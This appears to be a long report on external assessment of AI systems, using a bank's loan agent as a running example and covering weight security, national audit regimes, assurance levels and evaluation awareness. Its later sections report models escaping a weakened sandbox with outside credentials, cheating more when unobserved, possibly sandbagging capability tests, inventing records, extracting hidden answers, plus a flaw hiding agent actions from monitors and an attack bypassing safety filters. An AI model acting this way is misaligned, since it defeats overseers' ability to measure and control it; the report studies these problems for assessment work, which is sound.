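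RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al.) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
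| SL5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The researchers estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The security levels therefore rest partly on expert judgement, which testing has to supplement. A hired team might try to copy a dummy file of weights and report how far it got, how long it took and whether anyone noticed. For SL3, some of the team should start with an employee's access. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a developer should also treat its own AI agents as possible insiders.

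No private team can fully imitate the attacker in SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an early attempt to turn the level into requirements, defines it only as protection that "could plausibly thwart" that attacker's operations. Attackers also may not need to steal the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how behind a model, and some of that know-how can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation.

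There is much less public evidence about the security of model weights than about jailbreaks. OpenAI lists its security measures for Astra, including encryption, isolated test environments and extra monitoring. These measures are sensible, but a list of them is weaker evidence than a report from testers who tried to bypass them.

### What is a failed attack worth?

If a team attacks the loan agent for a week and fails, the agent may be secure, or the team may have missed something. Suppose the bank starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If the team would find such a flaw only 20% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to 44%:

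(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If the team would find it 90% of the time, the chance drops to 9%. To estimate how often the team finds flaws, the bank can plant a few in a copy of the agent and count how many the team finds. The zero-failure bound doesn't help here, because it holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test.

Even a very long test can miss the method that eventually works. In over 3,700 hours of human attacks on the filters around Anthropic's models, only one attack succeeded completely. AISI then developed an automated attack that got past the filters. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because defences that examine one exchange at a time have trouble stopping this kind of attack.

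Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore cost and test only whether an attacker with plenty of computing power can break a defence. Nearly every defence fails this test. But an imperfect defence can be enough for a bank if breaking it costs more than the attacker gains. Suppose a fraudster spends 5,000 euros developing an attack, and each success raises a limit by at most 500 euros. He profits only if the attack succeeds more than ten times, so the bank has a good chance of deterring him if it can notice and repair the flaw before then.

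AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay misuse, giving everyone else time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

This is a good reply, as long as the costs are realistic. The fraudster can spread his 5,000 euros over forty banks if they all rent the same model, and a government that wants a model's weights may not care about the price. Costs can also fall quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50.

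The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the model ran without its usual safeguards. A well-guarded bank would be harder to break into. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

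## Who can carry out an external assessment, and by what steps?

The bank could run every test described so far itself, but it would also decide which tests to run and which results to report. In an external assessment, someone else makes at least some of those decisions. Depending on the country and the system, this may be a government institute, a panel of experts, a certification company or a hired auditor. They all follow steps in much the same order.

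### From a claim to an expiry date

Suppose an assessor is checking the bank's claim that a loan officer can stop the agent within 60 seconds at any hour, after which no letters go out and no credit limits change. She and the bank first agree on the scope. It has to include the mail program, the ledger of credit limits and the night shift, because the claim covers all of them, but it can leave out whether the agent's scores are fair. If the bank excludes the mail program because another department runs it, the assessor can only test a narrower claim, which her report has to state.

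The assessor then chooses the criteria, meaning the results that will count as a pass. A law or standard may supply these, but the national documents on controllable AI contain no figures, so the assessor has to set her own before she sees any results. She might plan to press the stop button 300 times and allow no failures, which would support a failure rate below about 1%. If 100 of those presses happen at night, they would support only a rate below about 3% for the night shift.

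Agreeing on access usually takes longer. If a restart takes ten minutes, 300 presses would halt the bank's lending for 50 hours, so the bank will probably offer a copy of the agent for most of them. The assessor then needs evidence that the copy matches the real system, logs that the agent can't alter, and permission to press the real button a few times without warning the officer on duty. The contract should also settle at this point what she may publish, because the bank will be much less generous after a bad result.

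The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes assessors who check a developer's own work from those who apply their own methods. To check the developer's work, an assessor can repeat its tests, review their design, or follow the whole argument from the results to the conclusion. Repeating the bank's twenty button presses would probably give twenty more successes. A review of the design would reveal that the bank had pressed the button only on a Tuesday morning, but it would miss a bug in the program that records the stopping times. To find that bug, the assessor has to time the stops herself. According to the Forum, assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, because full replication is expensive.

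Suppose the agent stops in time in 298 of the 300 trials, and both failures happen during the nightly backup. The plan allowed no failures, so the evidence doesn't support the claim. The draft report should list the system version, the dates, the method, both failures and anything the assessor couldn't examine.

The bank then gets a chance to correct the draft. If it can show that the assessor's clock was wrong in one trial, she should fix the report. If it replies that it has since moved the backup to a quieter system, she should include the reply in the report and leave the finding unchanged. She can test the repaired agent later, under a new plan. If she doesn't separate factual errors from later repairs, this step easily becomes a negotiation over wording.

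A published report that names the hour when the stop button fails would help a thief. The public version might therefore say only that the agent failed the test under certain conditions, while the bank and its regulator get the details.

Finally, the finding needs conditions under which it lapses. For the stop button, these might be a change to the stop software, a new tool for the agent or a smaller night shift. A new version of the rented model matters less for this finding if the stop mechanism is outside the model, but it would immediately end a finding about the accuracy of the agent's decisions. The assessor can't see any of these changes from outside, so the bank has to promise to report them. A fixed expiry date, perhaps after a year, limits how long an outdated finding stands if the bank forgets.

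### Government institutes

Britain's AISI tests models with their developers' permission. No British law requires a company to submit a model for testing, and the company faces no penalty if the model does badly. AISI mostly examines dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and relies on the developer to fix the problems it finds. This has worked fairly well, for instance when OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after AISI's reports in 2025. But a company that disliked the results could stop giving AISI access.

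CAISI, the American testing centre, also depends on agreements with developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models before their release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026), so they presumably don't expect it to be much of a burden.

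A month is enough to run existing tests, but probably not to build new ones. AISI needed five months for its simulated company network.

EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the American order's aims, which include hardening government and private computer systems against outside threats and protecting American inventions from theft. Government testers with those aims will look for hacking ability. They have no reason to check whether a bank's agent treats freelancers fairly, and they would see only the model the bank rents, not the agent.

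### Europe's internal control and notified bodies

For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the EU AI Act has providers assess conformity themselves through internal control, with no outside party involved. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system.

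If the bank is the provider of the loan agent, this is first-party assessment, even if it is formally documented. The national authority that supervises the bank can later order the bank to correct or withdraw the agent, and seek a fine.

A smaller group of systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated and reported to the European Commission. A provider of a system that identifies people by their faces has to use one unless it has fully applied the EU's official standards. AI in products such as medical devices is generally assessed by the body that already checks the product. The notified body studies the documentation, can demand further evidence or run its own tests, and refuses the certificate if the system doesn't meet the requirements. Without the certificate, the provider can't lawfully put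 the system on the market. For face identification, a certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

It is a little strange that a camera system may need an outside check while a system that decides who gets a home loan doesn't. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited the role of professional certifiers outside product safety, at least at first, because certifiers have most of their experience in that field. The worry about the supply of assessors was reasonable, but the limit leaves loan applicants relying on the bank's own assessment of its system.

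The technology company that rents out the model has separate duties if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is one way to meet them. Companies that signed its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the external tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

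The exception for failed searches could matter a great deal if, as the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of leading models. The Forum represents the companies that would use the exception, but it is probably right about the shortage.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can restrict or recall the model and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than AISI's but too new to have much of a record.

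### Filing and re-examination in China

In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. It must also check the service against TC260's standard, or pay a testing firm to do so. Hundreds of services have gone through this procedure. The regulator can withhold registration, so a company can't simply ignore a bad result as it could in Britain.

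Another part of the government is building a common test. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help. The planned benchmark covers 31 risks and six areas, including robustness, privacy and "trustworthiness". It will combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system many unusual inputs. The centre says existing frameworks don't meet the need for a standard testing platform. The companies that help build the test will know it unusually well, and they will presumably also take it.

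The ethics measures of April 2026 apply even earlier, before a project begins. Under the ordinary procedure, as translated by Geopolitechs, at least five members must attend the ethics committee's meeting. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. An applicant who disagrees can appeal within three working days. If the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

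An outside panel has to re-examine three kinds of work after the committee has approved it:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or personal health.

A ministry or provincial authority organises the panel, which gives its opinion within 30 days of the application. The committee must then follow up on the project, generally at least every six months, compared with every twelve for other work. Authorities may also delegate a re-examination to a service centre, an organisation that carries out ethics reviews for others. A centre that reviewed a project can't re-examine it.

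The panel's experts check only whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. They can do this from the documents, without testing whether the system can be stopped. The committee makes the final decision but must base it on the panel's opinion. A project can skip the panel if it already needs a registration or licence that covers ethics, which probably exempts many systems that can influence public opinion.

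The loan agent probably wouldn't need the panel's review either. It is highly autonomous, but a refused loan isn't a risk to safety or health in the usual sense. A bank in Shanghai would therefore have its own committee review the agent, much as a bank in Paris would sign its own declaration.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028.

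The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Much of the audit involves checking whether the company follows a safety framework that it wrote itself. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as how the company recognises a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, but the company chooses the thresholds and can make the framework easier to follow by setting less demanding ones.

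The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final text, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, the auditor will have trouble checking a long calculation. The auditor's signed report must describe the methods used, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

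The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A report that lists failures carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue over a violation, including a failure to have the audit done, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, and bad publicity may well cost the company more.

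Two California laws of 9 September 2026 deal with the assessors rather than the companies. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for reasons including false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

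Using one of these organisations is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The press release also calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, although Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier. The main incentive for an audit is that a court can take it into account if somebody sues over harm done by an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case. Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 isn't limited to giant developers, so a Californian bank could have its loan agent assessed and mention the result in court.

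AB 1405 requires California to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. SB 813 uses the same phrase for audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and members of the public can report misconduct to the state. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions. Registration mainly lets a customer find out who the auditor is and whom to complain to. It doesn't appear to test whether the auditor understands AI.

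The Illinois and California deadlines are poorly aligned. Illinois developers will need auditors from the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to exist.

### The White House Accord and Congress

The federal government has chosen a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is one page long, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

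That page describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks whether the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then examines the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the six companies could hire different auditors who test different things.

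Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. If they meet these dates, American developers will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

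There is no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit, but the accord might still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A court might one day ask a careless developer why it had no external auditor when its six largest competitors did.

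Congress has considered requiring audits but hasn't passed a law that does so. A draft bill from June 2026 would have required audits of the leading developers every six months and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which originally would have barred states from imposing new third-party audit requirements. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of that version wasn't yet public.

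The argument over state laws affects whether audits happen at all, as well as who orders them. Companies want a single set of rules for the whole country, and reasonably so, since auditing the same controls twice under slightly different laws would waste time. The engrossed Illinois bill addresses this by letting a company comply through a federal law that requires audits at least as strict. The opposite risk is that a federal law blocks the state audits and puts nothing as strong in their place. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, complained about a three-year block on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

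Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but expects divided government to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster.

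### Who checks the assessor?

Anyone can issue a certificate, so the usual remedy is to assess the assessor through accreditation. An accreditation body examines an organisation's methods, staff and safeguards against bias, watches the staff at work, and returns periodically to check that the organisation has maintained its standards. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, Britain has UKAS, and the United States has several that compete. Accreditation covers only particular kinds of work, so a laboratory accredited to test lifts is not automatically accredited to test loan agents.

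The international standards set different requirements for different kinds of assessor.

| Assessor | Standard | What the loan agent's bank would get |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measured results, such as 300 stopping times |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | An expert judgement after examining the system |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate that the agent meets a product standard |
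| Verification body | ISO/IEC 17029 | A statement on whether a specific claim is true |
| Certifier of AI management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | A certificate that the bank manages AI in an orderly way |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the only standard in the table written specifically for AI. It adds requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. One requirement is that their auditors know enough about AI to judge what they see.

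A 42001 certificate shows that the bank has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and has a procedure for correcting mistakes, but not that the stop button works. A good management system makes it more likely that somebody will test the button, but a bank could still hold a valid certificate when its agent ignores a stop command. A customer who wants to know whether the button works needs an assessment from a laboratory or a verification body.

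Accreditation also depends on a sound test method. A laboratory can show that it times a stop command correctly because timing methods are well established. It is much harder to show that a test reliably predicts whether an agent will stay within its instructions, when OpenAI's and AISI's tests rank the same two models in opposite orders. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that technical standards for testing the most advanced abilities didn't exist. Until they do, an accreditation body can check that an assessor is careful and honest, but it has little basis for deciding whether the assessor's results are valid.

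Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. But the company picks the auditors, so it is the first to judge their competence. Few auditing standards for the safety of leading models are generally accepted.

### Which forms exist today?

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Form | Who acts | Trigger | What they examine | If the result is bad | Status |
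|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State institutes (UK, US) | Government testers | Agreement with the developer | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | The developer decides what to repair | Operating |
| Internal control (EU) | The provider itself | Putting a high-risk system into service | Its own documents and processes | It may not declare conformity; authorities can act later | On paper until December 2027 |
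| Notified body (EU) | Designated independent organisation | The same, for some biometric systems and products | Documents, and tests where needed | No certificate, so no sale | Operating under older product laws; on paper for the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| Code of practice (EU) | External evaluators | A new model with systemic risk | The model | The company has to reconsider the risk | In force for signatories, with exceptions |
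| Commission evaluation (EU) | Commission or its experts | Missing information or suspected systemic risk | The model and its documents | Changes, recall or a fine | Available since August 2026 |
| Filing (China) | The company or a testing firm, then the regulator | Launch of a public generative service | Samples of output, data and safeguards | No registration | Operating |
| Expert re-examination (China) | Panel organised by the authorities | A project on the official list | The ethics committee's opinion | The committee rejects the project or requires changes | In force since April 2026 |
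| Annual audit (Illinois) | Hired auditor | Size of the developer | Compliance and internal controls | Publication, and possibly a lawsuit | On paper until January 2028 |
| Verification organisations (California) | Designated private bodies | The company's own choice | Risks of a system or model | Depends on the contract | On paper; criteria due by January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Hired auditor and board committee | A voluntary promise | Internal controls | The board committee should have it repaired | Starting |

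State institutes and the Chinese filing procedure have the longest record of external assessment, but otherwise have little in common. AISI can examine a few models in depth but can't compel anyone to act on its findings. The Chinese regulator can keep a service off the market after a test that checks each sampled answer against a list of risks.

None of the ten requires an outsider to test the loan agent before it starts refusing people loans. A bank that wanted such a test now would have to arrange it privately. It could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI and hire a laboratory to press the stop button 300 times. The bank would choose and pay the laboratory, and decide who can read the report.

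## What can an external assessment verify?

Suppose the bank hires a good laboratory, gives it everything it asks for and promises to publish whatever it finds. The laboratory still couldn't confirm every claim about the loan agent, because some claims are much harder to prove than others.

An assessor can use records to confirm facts such as that the bank has installed a cap on limit changes or that a manager approved the current version of the agent on 4 May. Tests can put bounds on behaviour, such as how often the agent's decisions match the credit policy. But no current test can establish a general claim, such as that the agent will never act against its instructions, because the agent could receive endless different inputs and nobody can work out everything a language model will do by reading its weights.

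| Claim | Best available evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has installed a cap on limit changes | Configuration files and a look at the running software | The cap may have a bug, or somebody may switch it off tomorrow |
| A manager approved the current version | The decision record and an interview with her | She may have signed without reading |
| Decisions match the credit policy in at least 98 cases out of 100 | A large sample of decisions | The bound covers only similar applications under similar conditions |
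| The agent will never act against its instructions | None that settles it | Any untested case may be the exception |

The bank can sometimes replace a general claim about the model with a narrower one about the software around it. If the ledger program blocks any increase of more than 500 euros without approval, an assessor can read that program, test it at 500 and 501 euros, and look for ways around it. This works for actions that a simple program can detect, but not for others, such as sending a misleading letter.

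### What each kind of access adds

For years, most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. A tester limited to queries must guess which inputs will cause trouble, and when she finds a failure, she can't easily tell what inside the model produced it. For these reasons, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls for white-box access, which lets assessors examine and alter a model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. In response to companies' worries about leaks, the paper suggests that assessors could work on the premises, or through an interface that lets them run experiments without copying the weights.

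An assessor who can only query the loan agent can find out that postcodes affect its decisions, but not whether the model, the bank's instructions or a filter is responsible. If she can also switch the filters off, she can test the parts separately. Seeing the probabilities behind the model's answers helps too. An approval with a probability of 0.51 may look the same as one with a probability of 0.99, but rewording a sentence could easily turn the first into a refusal.

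An assessor with access to a model's internals can calculate some things she would otherwise have to guess. If the model scores applications, she can use the weights to work out which small changes to an application would move the score most, and test those first. She can also train a copy of the model a little further, which may reveal a concealed ability.

Training records show where a model's behavior came from. OpenAI found in such records that its models had been rewarded for probing their surroundings, which questioning the models could not have established. The records can also show that a model saw the test questions during training. Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to check records of computing power use. If a developer reports one training run on 10,000 chips but the records show 15,000 in use, the assessor can ask what the other 5,000 were doing.

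Assessors can interview staff and read decision records to check whether people follow the written procedures. The bank's manual might state that the night officer can stop the agent, but she might tell the assessor that nobody gave her the password. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that researchers with access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring, though they had not verified the company's repairs.

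Brundage and colleagues think an assessor should do as financial auditors do and draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. This seems right, because otherwise a company could improve its result by showing less.

### The four assurance levels

An assurance level indicates how much confidence a report's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of the leading AI companies. The level is a rating of the evidence, not the company, so an assessor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

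AAL-1 gives limited assurance. The assessor spends a few weeks or months on one system, queries several versions of it, reads a limited set of internal documents and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. After three weeks of testing, she might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. She could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or anything the company hides. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI.

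AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and takes at least several months. The assessor gets partial access to the models' internals, interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's tests. She might report that she reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its own release procedure. She should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but she still assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving her. An audit might cost a million dollars or more. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026 and set it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

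AAL-3 gives high assurance. The assessors stay for years, see all the models' internals, monitor the company continuously and may examine anything that concerns them. They could conclude that they can see every major training run, and that the accounts of computing power rule out an undisclosed run above an agreed size. Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment, could still fool them.

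AAL-4 gives very high assurance and borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. It assumes that the company has plenty of money and will cheat whenever it can. Several teams with no shared dependencies make unannounced inspections and may take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They could conclude from hardware checks and cryptographic logs that the company has kept a promise not to train a model further for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion, though a completely new method of evasion could still fool them.

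Brundage and colleagues don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically and organisationally feasible yet. They guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments begin soon. Either could cost several million dollars a year.

Few banks would spend $300,000 on checking one loan agent. The laboratory can still report how long it tested, what it could see and which of the bank's statements it accepted without checking, which is the information an assurance level would convey. But a high level wouldn't make up for a poor test, because an assessor with complete access for three years could still measure the wrong thing.

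### When the model recognises the test

The assurance levels mostly concern mistakes and deception by the company. But a model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then changes its behaviour, the test results can mislead an honest company as badly as they mislead the assessor.

Let p be the failure rate in ordinary use, r the share of tests that the model recognises, and q its failure rate on those tests. The assessor then observes this failure rate:

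rq + (1 − r)p

Suppose the loan agent fails in 5% of ordinary cases, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then p = 0.05, r = 0.8 and q = 0, so the observed rate is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The chance that 100 independent tests show no failure is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the agent recognised no tests, its chance of passing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so passing them all would normally be strong evidence against a 5% failure rate. Because this agent recognises some tests, it passes all 100 more than a third of the time.

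An assessor who knew that r was 80% and q was zero could correct for this by running more tests. Normally she needs about 300 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Here she would need about 1,500, because only a fifth of the tests are informative. But she rarely knows either number, and if the model recognises every test, running more won't help.

The newest measurements suggest that models often recognise tests, and increasingly so. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript from its automated behaviour tests. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test affected what the model did, and a score of 6 or more means that it shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,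 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness improved the model's behaviour or by how much, so the difference between p and q in the formula is missing.

Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the same release, the company reported running over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

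The model may have learned to stay within bounds, or it may have learned to recognise when it is being tested. Opus 5.5 has almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 but went out of bounds in only 3.3% of scenarios, so awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, although the two sets of figures come from different tests.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points to a stronger effect. peralice gave models a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one environment and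 calls it very tentative.

The bank's assessor could run the same comparison with little effort. If the loan agent behaves better when she announces a test, her other results are probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, she has learned less, because the agent may have recognised the test without being told.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests. But ranking models by this ability is risky. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The choice of model used to generate the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in the measurements, and could change which model scored higher. A prompt that drew out the ability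 in one model could leave another performing little better than chance.

### Awareness can also make a model look worse

OpenAI found in November 2026 that models behaved worse when they thought someone was watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, which tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Their reasoning included statements that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

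The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for a trick and ignored it. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models are a small sample.

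An assessor therefore can't just multiply every observed failure rate by five. If the loan agent fails in 10% of the tests it recognises and 5% of ordinary cases, and again recognises 80% of tests, she will observe a 9% failure rate, nearly double the real one. Test scores can still be useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help a bank choose between two models even though it gave the wrong failure rate for both.

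A related problem is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that a misaligned model would do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

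One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them from the same point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models recognise these simulations as tests about as rarely as they mistake real use for a test. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did.

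The bank could similarly replay last month's applications through a new version of its agent. It would have to simulate the ledger's replies, and a balance that didn't match the applicant's bank statement might reveal to the agent that it was being tested. OpenAI warns of the same problem with its simulated tools and expects models to get better at noticing such mismatches. The replay should also last as long as the real work, because a test of single applications may miss what an agent does after a week of processing them.

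OpenAI also gives AI auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents change the task, watch what the model does and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how common it is, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong.

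### How scoring changes the result

Assessors can report very different numbers from the same runs, depending on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, under three scoring rules.

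| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

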